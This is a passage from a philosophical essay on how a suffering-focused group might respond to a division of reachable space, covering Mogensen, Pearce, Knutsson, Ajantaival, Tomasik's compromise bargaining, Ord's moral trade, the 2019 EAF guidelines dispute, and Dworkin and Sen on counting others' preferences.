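Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept the conclusion, and he doubts that Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" supports it. In the story, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a small room. Most citizens accept this, but a few leave for good, and many readers side with them. Mogensen suspects that these readers object to the citizens using the child. They could object to that and still think that enough happiness could outweigh her misery. When he imagines her in a far-off country, where her misery doesn't benefit the city but helping her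 would destroy it, he no longer has the same reaction.

Mogensen's changed story is close to a divided cosmos. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies in *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* that the child's misery is mild compared with the worst that can happen, and that people may oppose destroying a city for reasons unrelated to the value of happy lives. The Center suggests imagining that nobody exists yet and asking whether to create these beings at all. People would face that choice with unsettled galaxies, so I think the Center's version fits a division better before settlement. Mogensen's fits better afterwards, when helping the victims might mean disrupting billions of happy lives.

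The story raises another difficulty for the suffering-focused side because, as Mogensen observes, the child still suffers after some citizens walk away. A group that refused a division and did nothing else would be in the same position as those citizens.

### Pearce's duty of rescue

On his website, HedWeb, Pearce answers an objection from Tom Murcko, who pointed out that anyone who thinks we must abolish suffering on Earth seems committed to spreading through the universe and abolishing it everywhere. Pearce largely accepts this. He thinks utilitarians anywhere must look after the well-being of every sentient being they can reach, if it is technically feasible to help. He compares this to saving a drowning toddler, which we would do even though the child might grow up to be Hitler's grandfather.

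In his conference slides, *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, Pearce (2025) asks whether a civilisation that has ended suffering on Earth has done all it must. He answers that it has if Earth is the only inhabited planet within reach, but not if evolution has produced suffering animals elsewhere. He would prefer to reprogram those animals so that they no longer suffer, and considers ending their existence politically unacceptable. Robots that build copies of themselves as they travel would carry out the rescue. Pearce estimates that they would need millions or perhaps tens of millions of years to cover a galaxy of 400 billion stars, and that the expansion of the universe may put everything beyond our local supercluster of galaxies out of reach.

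This is a constructive way to refuse a division. Instead of a share of territory, Pearce's followers would demand the right to enter any region where beings suffer and cannot help themselves. However, Pearce has alien wildlife in mind, which nobody governs. A region whose people had considered their animals or prisons and decided to keep them would resist, and that resistance could cause suffering too. Pearce's comparison with a drowning toddler doesn't cover a case where the parents would use force to prevent the rescue.

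Rescuers would also need to know whom to rescue. Pearce believes that digital computers cannot have experiences, because he thinks they cannot combine separate pieces of information into a single mind. In his view, even a trillion robots trained with a supposedly painful algorithm would need no help, so his rescuers would leave them behind even if he were wrong and they could suffer. He proposes to send AI systems that he believes feel nothing, and his slides don't explain how such systems could tell which creatures do feel.

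Another doubt is whether going into space to reduce suffering would work. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, puts the probability that human space colonisation causes more suffering than it reduces at about 70%, leaving aside the effects of compromise. For most of the ways colonisation could help, he sees others in which it could do at least as much harm. For example, robots that can alter a biosphere could also be used to spread life to other planets.

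Pearce can accept a divided cosmos as long as nobody in it suffers. He told Raal that he would welcome a future in which a rich civilisation of very happy people lived in a bubble, surrounded by vast expanses of matter arranged for pure bliss. Classical utilitarians would get nearly everything they want, and people who prefer a recognisable way of life would keep theirs.

### Would an empty universe be better still?

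Critics of negative utilitarianism would say that its supporters don't want a better division. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill all humans instantly and painlessly. If people lived on, they would suffer at least a little, so a negative utilitarian would have to say the ruler had a duty to use the weapon. Smart thought this would obviously be wicked. By the same reasoning, an absolute negative utilitarian should prefer an empty universe to any division in which somebody gets a toothache, so others would have reason to worry about negotiating with her over who gets which galaxy.

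Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarians face a parallel objection. They judge acts by the sum of happiness minus suffering, and they too hold that only well-being has value in itself. Knutsson imagines a paradise without suffering, where someone could kill the inhabitants and replace them with others who would have slightly more well-being in total. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right.

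Knutsson then considers how a traditional utilitarian might defend her theory. She could say that it recommends killing everyone in fewer possible situations, but Knutsson answers that nobody has explained how to count possible situations. She could also say that such an act would never have the best results in real life, or that good people should follow rules against killing rather than calculate each time, but negative utilitarians can make both of these arguments too. Knutsson himself finds the traditional theory's implication more objectionable than the negative theory's. People sometimes accept killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, but hardly anyone accepts killing to create more happiness.

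This is a good reply to a total utilitarian who wants a slice of the cosmos for herself and considers negative utilitarians too dangerous to deal with. It does nothing to persuade people who reject both theories because they believe in rights. Knutsson also deliberately focuses on the act of killing, and there is nobody to kill in regions that are still empty. Without the killing, Smart's objection becomes a claim about value, that a galaxy full of joy where somebody has a toothache is still better than an empty one. Knutsson answers that no experience is positive, but few people will agree. He reports that at the high points of his life he has mainly felt relief, sometimes with excitement about what to do next. He admits that he doesn't know what more to say to someone who describes such experiences differently.

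Lexical threshold views are less exposed to the charge because they accept minor suffering, such as toothache. Mogensen points out that someone who holds such a view could also set her threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life that bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that she can count killing and the violation of rights as evils in themselves, comparable to the worst lives. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to rescue negative utilitarianism by minimising unmet needs instead of suffering.

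### The minimalist reply

The Center for Reducing Suffering also defends views on which nothing has positive value in itself. In *Peacefulness, nonviolence, and experientialist minimalism*, Ajantaival (2022) calls these views "minimalist" because they hold that the less there is of something bad, the better. On such views, a world full of perfectly untroubled lives is as good as an empty one, and no world is better than either. Many more people want the world with untroubled lives. Ajantaival therefore considers it "misleading and needlessly divisive" to present emptiness as the minimalist ideal. A minimalist can ask the people in other regions to live without suffering and doesn't have to wish that they weren't there.

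He concedes that a minimalist would have to judge a near-perfect paradise with one trivial problem slightly worse than nothing. But in practice, he thinks minimalists have strong reasons to cooperate with people who hold other values and not to aim for an empty world. The difference between no future and a decent one, in which people take suffering seriously, is much smaller than the difference between a decent future and an awful one. Suppose, for illustration, that a decent future contained 1,000 units of suffering and an awful one a million. Emptying the decent future would prevent 1,000 units. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the awful future to the decent one would prevent 9,990 units in expectation, and nearly everyone would be glad to help with that.

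Nobody knows how common life is in the reachable universe, or whether another civilisation would use its galaxies more cruelly than humans would. If humans are able and willing to prevent suffering, a minimalist may want them to hold as much of space as possible. Ajantaival recommends treating non-violence as a practically absolute rule, partly because he expects a more ruthless world to produce more suffering.

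This gives other groups good reason to negotiate with minimalists, though perhaps not to stop worrying entirely. Knutsson considers a similar appeal to rules and finds it an unsatisfactory defence of the theory, because an act that breaks the best rules could still be right by the theory's own standard. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Knutsson is asking whether the theory is true, while Ajantaival is asking what someone who believes it should do. A group that had to share a cosmos with minimalists would mostly care about the second question.

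### Refusing, compared with what?

Ajantaival's comparison of decent and awful futures also creates a problem for anyone who would refuse every division. The argument from impartiality shows that suffering in region 40 is as bad as suffering next door. But this would also be true without a treaty, and there might then be more suffering.

A lexical threshold view doesn't change this. On such a view, no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, but one amount of extreme suffering can still be compared with another. Mogensen's formula even implies that less is better. Adding one tortured life to 950 makes things worse, whatever good lives come with it, and adding 50 makes things worse still. So 950 tortured lives are better than 1,000, however happy everyone else is in the second case.

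This illustration uses invented probabilities and returns to the 100 regions that would contain 1,000 units of suffering without a division, and 950 if the suffering-focused group got five of them. All of the suffering is above a lexical threshold. If the group refuses, there is a 10% chance that its refusal persuades everyone to abolish suffering, a 60% chance that the others go ahead without it, and a 30% chance of a conflict that raises the total to 3,000. If it signs but keeps pressing for change, it has a 20% chance of eventually persuading the other regions to halve their suffering. If it signs and gives up all further claims, it has no such chance.

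| Choice | Possible totals | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the division | 0 (10%), 1,000 (60%), 3,000 (30%) | 1,500 |
| Accept it as final | 950 (100%) | 950 |
| Accept it as a bargain | 950 (80%), 475 (20%) | 855 |

On these numbers, the group should sign and keep pressing. Refusal does worst, mainly because of the risk of conflict. If that risk is fixed at 30%, the chance of persuading everyone would have to exceed 65% for refusal to beat even a final division. With no risk of conflict, a 5% chance would make refusal as good as a final division. People who agree completely about ethics may therefore still disagree about whether to refuse, because they expect different things to happen next.

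The table assumes that the group wants to minimise the expected amount of extreme suffering. Mogensen mentions an objection that lexical views lead to absurd results under uncertainty, and their supporters differ in how they handle risk. Someone might instead want to maximise the chance that no extreme suffering happens anywhere. She would refuse the division, because refusing leaves a 10% chance of that, while signing rules it out. But her rule treats 3,000 units as no worse than 950, which is a strange view for someone who cares about each victim.

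Ajantaival warns against perfectionism, in which people value the last step towards an ideal world more than any earlier step of the same size. He cites a study in which participants preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 920, though most agreed on reflection that saving 230 was better. A division that prevents 50 units of suffering out of 1,000 looks feeble for the same reason, but the victims it spares gain as much as they would if they were the last ones left.

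One reason to refuse doesn't depend on these sums. Mogensen thinks that the people who walk away from Omelas want to avoid being complicit in a wrong, and a suffering-focused person could feel the same about signing a treaty. She might say that signing one that assigns region 40 to torturers helps to authorise what they do there, even if more people would suffer without it. I doubt that this justifies refusing every division. She can agree not to fight over region 40 without accepting that its owners may do as they please, and the extra victims of a conflict would have good reason to resent her for putting her own innocence first. But the worry about complicity does count heavily against agreeing that the matter is closed.

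The other groups may offer the division only on condition that she accepts it as final. In this example, signing would still lead to less expected suffering than refusing, 950 units rather than 1,500. But giving up her claim would add 95 units compared with a treaty that left her free to press for change. That figure depends on a 20% chance of changing anyone's mind, which may be far too low for a settlement meant to last millions of years.

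## The case for trading territory for less suffering elsewhere

A suffering-focused group that is offered five regions could also trade them to its neighbours and ask them in return to reduce the suffering in their own regions. The group has little use for territory beyond keeping it empty, while many of its neighbours would like more. Tomasik set out the theory behind such exchanges in an essay written in 2013 and last revised in 2018. He argues that groups with different values would usually do better to compromise than to fight for control of everything.

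### Ecologists and welfarists

In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to drastically reduce the suffering in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and Tomasik supposes that the winner can impose its values on all of reachable space. Each side scores victory as 100 and defeat as 0. If they are evenly matched, each can expect 50 from the race, which is the disagreement point.

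The welfarists then propose a compromise in which they would remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of every species and add robots and simulations that look like wildlife but don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as winning. Each side would then be certain of getting 60% of the value of winning, instead of having an even chance of getting all of it or none.

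Both sides gain because they care most about different things. An ecologist who mainly values variety and big, majestic animals loses little when the termites are gone, while a welfarist who counts suffering animals gains a great deal because most of those animals are small.

To put numbers on other compromises, Tomasik uses a simple curve. If a is the welfarists' score and d is the ecologists', the best available compromises satisfy

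d = 100 − a²/100

The ecologists lose only 1 point when the welfarists gain their first 10, but they lose 19 when the welfarists gain their last 10. Because the ecologists' losses start small and grow, both sides can have about 62 points at once, whereas an even fight gives them 50 each on average.

The welfarists and ecologists could still fight if they disagreed about who would win. Suppose each side thought its own chance was 70%. Neither would accept a deal worth less than 70 to it, but a deal worth 70 to the welfarists is worth only 51 to the ecologists. Tomasik mentions such disagreement as one possible reason why animals and people fight as often as they do. He also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement to a war.

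### An uneven fight

Now suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. The disagreement point is 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists, and any compromise has to leave both at least that well off. On the curve, the welfarists can then get anything from 20 to about 44.7.

| Welfarists (a) | Ecologists (d) | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
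| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 28 | 92.2 | 8 | 12.2 | 97.3 |
| 33.3 | 88.9 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 118.5 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

To find the Nash solution, substitute the curve for d in the product of gains:

(a − 20)(d − 80) = (a − 20)(20 − a²/100)

At the maximum its derivative is zero:

20 + 0.4a − 0.03a² = 0

The positive solution is a = 33.3, which makes d = 88.9. Tomasik's table goes up in steps of two, so its best entry is 34 for the welfarists and about 88 for the ecologists. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives 33.5 and 88.8, so the choice between the two rules makes hardly any difference.

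With a fifth of the power, the welfarists get a third of what they want, and the ecologists still get nearly nine tenths. But these figures depend on an invented curve. If the curve were a straight line from one side's victory to the other's, the ecologists would lose a point for every point the welfarists gained, and there would be nothing to gain from a deal. A suffering-focused group therefore does well out of bargaining if others can meet its first demands without giving up much. Training robots more gently might require little sacrifice, but a ban on wilderness would require a great deal from people who went into space to create it.

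Bargaining is also harder with more than two sides. Some of them can make a separate deal that excludes the rest, and Tomasik notes that economists have at least three competing rules for dividing the gains in such cases. In a cosmos with dozens of owners, the others could settle everything without a suffering-focused group.

### Suffering as pollution

Tomasik applies this to space by comparing suffering subroutines to pollution. Many groups might want to run learning programs that contain these subroutines, even though they don't want the suffering. Similarly, a factory owner doesn't want smoke but produces it because a cleaner process would cost more. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who suffer from pollution can sometimes pay the polluter to stop, provided that bargaining costs little and everyone knows who owns what. In Tomasik's version, negative utilitarians give up stars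 and planets they would otherwise have controlled. In return, the groups that receive them use slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer.

Absolute negative utilitarians can give up territory because they need only enough computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, and aren't trying to fill the cosmos with anything. Having little use for territory is a handicap if the cosmos is simply divided, but it becomes an advantage once they can trade, since the same territory may be worth a great deal to somebody else.

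She could bargain with her chance of gaining territory before anyone has divided space. Tomasik points out that, for a group that is neutral about risk, a chance of controlling everything is worth the same as an equivalent share for certain. A 5% chance of controlling all 100 regions and emptying them would leave 950 units of suffering on average, the same as if the group were certain to control five regions and emptied those.

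### Selling the five regions

In the 100-region example, a plain division leaves 950 units of suffering. Suppose instead that the suffering-focused group gives up its five empty regions, and in return the other groups cut suffering by 80% in every region, including the five they acquire. Each of the 100 regions then contains 2 units instead of 10, and the total is 200.

The other groups would also have to gain. Suppose they are linear in resources, and the reforms cost them a fraction c of what they value in each region. They would have 100 reformed regions instead of 95 unreformed ones, so they come out ahead if

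100(1 − c) > 95

which means that c must be below 5%. The suffering-focused group, for its part, gains from any cut of more than 5%. So any reform that removes more than 5% of the suffering at a cost of less than 5% can benefit everyone at the table. The next table adds invented costs for reforms of different depths.

| Deal | Regions the group keeps | Cut in suffering elsewhere | Cost to other groups | What the others have, in unreformed regions | Total suffering |
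|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain division | 5 | none | none | 95 | 950 |
| Sell two regions | 3 | 80% | 2% | 95.1 | 194 |
| Sell all five | 0 | 80% | 2% | 98 | 200 |
| Sell all five for more | 0 | 90% | 4% | 96 | 100 |
| Ask for too much | 0 | 95% | 7% | 93 | 50 |

If the other groups lose 2% by cutting suffering by 80%, two regions are just enough to compensate them. The group could keep its other three regions empty, but it would do better to trade them for further reforms that bring the total down to 100. The last deal would be even better for the group, but the other groups would refuse it because it would leave them with less than they had.

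Someone with a weighted view might be more reluctant to trade, since she could fill her five regions with happy people. Using the earlier figures of 2,000 units of happiness per region and a weight of 100 on suffering, a plain division is worth 105,000 to her. If she trades all five regions for an 80% cut in suffering that lowers the others' happiness by 2%, the result is worth 176,000. Even at a weight of 10, the trade is slightly better for her, at 194,000 compared with 190,500.

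However, the trade only works if the buyers want more territory. A group that mostly wants a good life near home may already have all the space it needs, so a few more galaxies would not persuade it to change anything. Total utilitarians are better trading partners because they value the hundredth region as much as the first. Forethought was pessimistic about trade between groups that value resources linearly, but it had in mind groups that compete for the same resources to build different things, whereas here only one side wants the territory.

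The group would also have to make sure that buyers accept the reforms before they take over any land. A region the group has kept empty will contain 2 units of suffering under a new owner who has accepted the reforms, and 10 under one who hasn't. A buyer who wanted the land for torture could cause far more. So the terms would have to cover the land that changes hands as well as the land the buyers already own.

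The group could make a separate offer to each neighbour instead of seeking one treaty that all of them must accept. It could offer each of the 95 regions a nineteenth of a region in exchange for reforms, and each could accept or refuse. If ten of them were responsible for nearly all the suffering, it could instead offer those ten half a region each. Each owner would then have one and a half regions, and would benefit as long as the reforms removed less than a third of what he valued there. This is an efficient use of five regions, but it rewards the owners who behave worst.

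Tomasik thinks the best time for such bargains is before the first probes leave, partly because negotiating between galaxies would be so slow. He also mentions an alternative to dividing space, in which everyone agrees on one compromise and every probe carries it. This would suit people with universe-wide values rather well, since the agreement would cover every region, but it would appeal much less to those who wanted a region so they could live by their own rules.

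### What suffering reducers can't buy

The result of a bargain depends on how much power each side has. If the suffering-focused group had one region instead of five, it could get only reforms that required the others to give up less than 1%, so it could not get the 80% cut, which requires 2%. Tomasik accepts this. He says we may dislike the principle that might makes right, but he sees no way to avoid it in a compromise among people who could otherwise fight.

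One of his examples is a farmer who thinks that African Americans should be slaves. A compromise between the farmer and his opponents would be more than 99% against slavery, because the opponents have nearly all the power. This result is reassuring only because the weaker side is also in the wrong. A suffering-focused group with a twentieth of the territory is also a weak side, and the beings who will suffer have no bargaining power except what such a group uses on their behalf.

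Since power can change, a small group also has to decide when to settle. Tomasik expects the movement to reduce wild animal suffering to grow, so he wouldn't accept a poor offer now. He compares this to founders deciding whether to sell a start-up. Waiting is risky too. His example is Groupon, a discount company that turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that on the stock market within two years.

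Some people would refuse to compromise however much territory they were offered. Tomasik reports that when people hold a value sacred, an offer of money can make them less willing to compromise on it. A community that believes a murderer deserves to suffer might be insulted by an offer of planets to give up that punishment. Such people are more open to exchanging one sacred value for another, so it might help to offer them something else they revere, such as the protection of a holy place. Suffering-focused people may also find a deal hard to accept. The one in the example leaves 200 units of suffering in place, and some would feel that they had helped trade away the victims.

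Two sides also gain nothing from a deal when they are neutral about risk and their aims are completely exclusive. Tomasik imagines one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If the first has a two-thirds chance of winning, it is indifferent between fighting and a guaranteed two thirds of the resources, and the second is indifferent between fighting and a guaranteed third. But even a small overlap between their aims makes a deal possible. If somebody invents a staple with room for a paperclip inside, the second agent can offer to build it in exchange for more than a third of the resources.

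No deal would satisfy both an absolute negative utilitarian and somebody who wants as much agony as possible, because she would sign only if it reduced the total and he would sign only if it increased it. She would therefore gain nothing by offering five regions to him, the owner she most wants to influence, unless he also wants something other than agony.

Agents with increasing returns are another exception. Tomasik describes one that wants to build a single enormous happy brain and values it by the square of its size. If M is all the matter in reach, an even chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2 to this agent, while half of it for certain is worth only (M/2)² = M²/4, so the agent would rather gamble than share. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

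### Ord's conditions for moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) treats such exchanges more generally. In its first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about farm animals, and her friend Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

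People can even trade when they are completely opposed on one issue. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. A negative utilitarian might trade in the same way with a sadist who also cared about something harmless.

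Ord defines moral trade as any trade that differences in moral views make possible. He calls it pure if both sides think the result morally better, and mixed otherwise. Trading regions to total utilitarians would be pure moral trade, because they would use the extra space to create more happiness. Trading regions to people who only wanted bigger estates would be mixed.

The parties need a default to compare offers with and a way to compensate any party that would lose. Ord suggests side payments, ideally in something that can be finely divided. Territory suits this well, since a region of galaxies contains billions of stars. He also considers tossing a coin to decide which side's project both will work on, but expects side payments to do better in most cases.

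The main practical obstacle is trust. One of the two kinds Ord distinguishes is factual trust, which is confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Victoria could show Paul her donation receipts, and both could put money in escrow, which anyone who broke the agreement would forfeit. Establishing this trust between regions in different galaxies is a very large problem that needs separate treatment. The suffering-focused group also hands over its territory once, while the others have to keep their promise for as long as their regions last.

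Consequentialists judge acts only by their results. Ord warns that most forms of consequentialism therefore imply breaking an agreement whenever that leads to better results, if nobody can enforce it and breaking it won't damage anyone's reputation. Once total utilitarians had received their extra stars, they might think it their duty to go back to the faster, painful algorithm. People with a strict rule against breaking promises would be safer partners, even if they cared less about suffering.

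The other kind is counterfactual trust, or confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. Paul might have given up meat anyway. Ord thinks contract law can't help with this, and that such trust matters least in short agreements of a year or so between people who know each other well. A settlement of the cosmos would be about as far from those conditions as possible.

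In the example, though, a mistake of this kind would add little suffering. If the other groups were going to make the 80% cut anyway, the suffering-focused group could have kept its five regions empty, for a total of 190 units of suffering. Trading them for the cut raises the total to 200. If the group wrongly assumes that the cut will come anyway and doesn't trade, the total stays at 950 instead of falling to 200. It should therefore trade unless it is almost 99% sure that the cut would happen without a trade. This assumes that it has nothing better to trade the regions for, but the two mistakes differ so much in size that a fairly suspicious group should still trade.

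Payment can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. Ord mentions that somebody who sees nothing wrong with meat might start eating it, hoping that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people who believed their offers did more harm than good would stop making them. This argument is less reassuring for a group whose concern about suffering is public knowledge, since others can exploit that concern even if the group makes no offers. At the extreme, this becomes extortion, which raises separate problems.

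Finally, a trade can be good by the standards of both parties but bad by the standards of people outside it. Ord expects this to be uncommon if people of all views take part, but the regions' future inhabitants can't take part. In the 100-region example, the deal spares most of the future victims but creates some new ones in the five regions that would otherwise have stayed empty.

### Cooperation among people who exist now

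People have little experience of moral trade. Before the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections, websites helped voters swap votes between states. A Ralph Nader supporter in a closely fought state would vote for Al Gore, and a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader in return. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge planned to match Republican and Democratic donations and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions. Ord remarks that there is strikingly little moral trade compared with ordinary commerce. Tomasik suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and that some donors may care more about showing which side they are on.

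Suffering-focused groups have nonetheless made cooperation part of their strategy. Tomasik has serious reservations about settling space, but he is willing to let others do it because they care about it so much, and he hopes they will take precautions against suffering in return. He thinks promoting compromise is one of the most important things suffering reducers can do, and that a future without compromise could be many times worse.

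Many people in effective altruism, a movement to work out how to do the most good, want above all to prevent human extinction, so that a large and flourishing future can follow. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) says that until 2018 these people had worked little with those who focus on s-risks. In 2019 the Center's parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), tried to change this through an exchange that resembled a moral trade. Each side would write about the future with more regard for what mattered to the other.

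Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) set out the suffering-focused side's half of the exchange in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*. They worried that readers might try to cause human extinction if they combined three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should always do whatever seems best by one's own values even if most people object, and that one should act on one's ideas literally. They therefore encouraged suffering-focused writers to focus on practical ways to reduce s-risks and say less about how the future could be bad overall. They also asked writers to present opposing arguments fairly, promote compromise, put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, and choose honesty where it conflicted with cooperation.

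Vollmer and colleagues defended this in terms of their own values as well as other people's. They thought an attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and could easily increase suffering. It would also destroy their reputation and exclude them from work on AI safety. They expected cooperation to bring them joint research retreats, advice from senior researchers, and better access to talented people and large donors.

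Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, wrote the companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019). He recommended that writers who hope for a great future acknowledge that it might contain terrible suffering even if humanity survives, and that they say when an argument assumes that creating happy people is good. He also recommended that they mention ways to prevent suffering on a vast scale where it seemed useful. Five organisations, including Open Philanthropy, and four individuals endorsed his document. Both sets of guidelines recommend Ord's paper on moral trade.

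### The dispute over the guidelines

In an October 2019 essay, Knutsson, who had been affiliated with EAF's research institute, objected that the organisations were privately coordinating which ideas about ethics people would discuss in public, and that EAF's guidelines covered academic publications as well as blogs and talks. EAF had shown him both documents in July 2019, the same month in which Open Philanthropy awarded it $1 million. Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators. Knutsson says that EAF staff also told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines.

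Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF hadn't written the guidelines. When he asked Open Philanthropy about this, it said it had nothing to add to its page about the grant. EAF's co-director Stefan Torges also declined to answer, by Knutsson's account. So the claim that the money depended on the guidelines remains an inference. Knutsson admits he published without first putting his criticisms to everyone concerned, and says he doesn't ascribe malicious intentions to anyone at EAF. He also suspects that EAF had softened the guidelines by September, after he criticised the July version.

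*Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, EAF's end-of-year review, publicly described the episode. EAF said that it had developed the guidelines with Beckstead and expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it cited Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. EAF therefore saw a connection between the guidelines and the grant, but this doesn't show that the grant was conditional. EAF conceded that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner, and it then made the guidelines public.

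A commenter on the review thought the trade might be uneven. Beckstead had asked his side to discuss terrible futures, which people who value happiness should worry about anyway, while EAF had asked suffering-focused writers to present arguments against their own moral views. EAF replied that the requests in the two documents were fairly similar, that balanced arguments would persuade more people, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The commenter still saw a difference in what each side was asked to do, but acknowledged that the result might be fair.

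Ord's conditions help explain why people disagreed about this exchange. Factual trust was relatively easy, since anyone can read what the other side publishes. Counterfactual trust was harder, because Vollmer and colleagues wrote that many of their recommendations would be worth following even if nobody reciprocated, and the commenter said much the same about Beckstead's. If both were right, neither side had given up much, and the agreement mostly helped them do what they already had reason to do. That would make it a modest success, but weak evidence that suffering-focused groups can obtain large concessions from others.

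The exchange also affected people outside it. Knutsson, a doctoral student in Stockholm, hadn't agreed to anything, but his own paper discussed the argument that EAF wanted people to frame more carefully. Readers who didn't know about the guidelines couldn't take them into account when judging what they read. The two sides also had very unequal power, because an officer of a major funder was negotiating with an organisation that wanted its support. Even if nobody attached a condition to the grant, EAF had an obvious reason to be accommodating.

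EAF's concessions included saying less about why the future might be bad. Giving up territory is safer for a group that hopes to ask for more later. A group that trades away five regions can still argue that the remaining 200 units of suffering are too many, so it has accepted the settlement only as a bargain. If it also agrees to be quieter about its moral views, it loses some of its ability to persuade the next generation of owners.

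## The case for leaving each region to itself

The other groups may refuse to discuss terms. They can argue that a group with five regions should look after those five, and that what happens in region 40 is the business of the people who run it. Philosophers and economists have long argued about when one person's wishes about another person's life should count. Some of their answers would rule out nearly everything a suffering-focused group wants to ask for.

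### Preferences about how others live

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) repeats his example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may like this policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that anyone who adds up people's preferences to find the best policy should count only the personal ones.

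The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it hates knowing a minority is present. If everyone's preferences count and the majority is large enough, removing the minority could be the best policy. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that real prejudice is never intense enough for this. Chang answers that it needn't be, because a bigger majority has the same effect. In a cosmos of 100 equally populous regions, the majority is already very big. Suppose everyone in region 40 values a harmless religion at 50 units, while everyone elsewhere dislikes it by 1 unit. There are 99 outsiders for each believer, so 99 units of dislike outweigh each believer's 50, and counting everyone's preferences favors eliminating the religion.

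Dworkin would exclude kind external preferences as well as hostile ones, so a suffering-focused group's concern for strangers in region 40 would not count either. He called including them double counting, since a person could then lose out because of what others think of him as well as what they want for themselves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that excluding these preferences is "undercounting", which fails to show equal concern for the people who hold them. Chang agrees that Dworkin's label begs the question. He thinks the better reason to exclude a racist's preference is its content, which denies others the equal concern that justifies adding up preferences.

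That reason doesn't seem to apply to the suffering-focused group, whose concern extends to everyone. The economist John Harsanyi at first excluded only antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, arguing that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. But he later excluded all external preferences, as does Chang. Chang worries that a planner who counts people's moral opinions will act on popular views because they are popular, even when he believes they are false.

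Chang does protect personal choices made for moral reasons, such as an environmentalist's decision to spend time recycling. By the same reasoning, the suffering-focused group could keep its own five regions empty, and nobody could treat this as a mistake to correct.

However, a moral view can be left out of the sum of preferences and still be right about how to do the sum. Dworkin uses his own moral view, a belief in equal concern and respect, to decide which preferences to include. A suffering-focused group can likewise argue that equal concern covers animals and digital minds in region 40 as well as the people who own them.

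### One book and two readers

The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, found that respecting people's private choices can conflict with giving them what they all want. In his examples, you should be free to paint your walls pink even if most people would like them white, and to sleep on your belly even if a "nosey" majority thinks you must sleep on your back.

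The other premise is the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better. Sen's example has a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude doesn't want to read it, but the thought of the lewd man enjoying it upsets him even more. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would be even happier to think of the prude squirming over it.

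| Reader | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each man may decide about his own reading, it is better that the lewd man reads the book than that nobody does, because he wants to. It is also better that nobody reads it than that the prude does, because the prude doesn't want to. But both men would rather have the prude read it than the lewd man, so by the Pareto principle that is better too. With ≻ again meaning "is better than", the ranking goes round in a circle:

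prude reads ≻ lewd man reads ≻ nobody reads ≻ prude reads

Whichever outcome society chooses, another one is better. Sen concluded that we should sometimes set aside the Pareto principle, even though everyone involved would prefer the outcome it recommends. Chang reports that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick went further and held that people's rights always come first. In his view, society may choose among the options that remain after people have exercised their rights.

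The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed to let the two men trade. If the prude agrees to read the book and the lewd man agrees not to, each gives up a right in exchange for something he wants more. Trading territory for reforms has the same form. Region 40 has a right to choose how it trains its robots, and it may give up that right because it would rather have more stars. So a region can insist on running its own affairs and still accept such a deal, while rejecting demands it hasn't agreed to.

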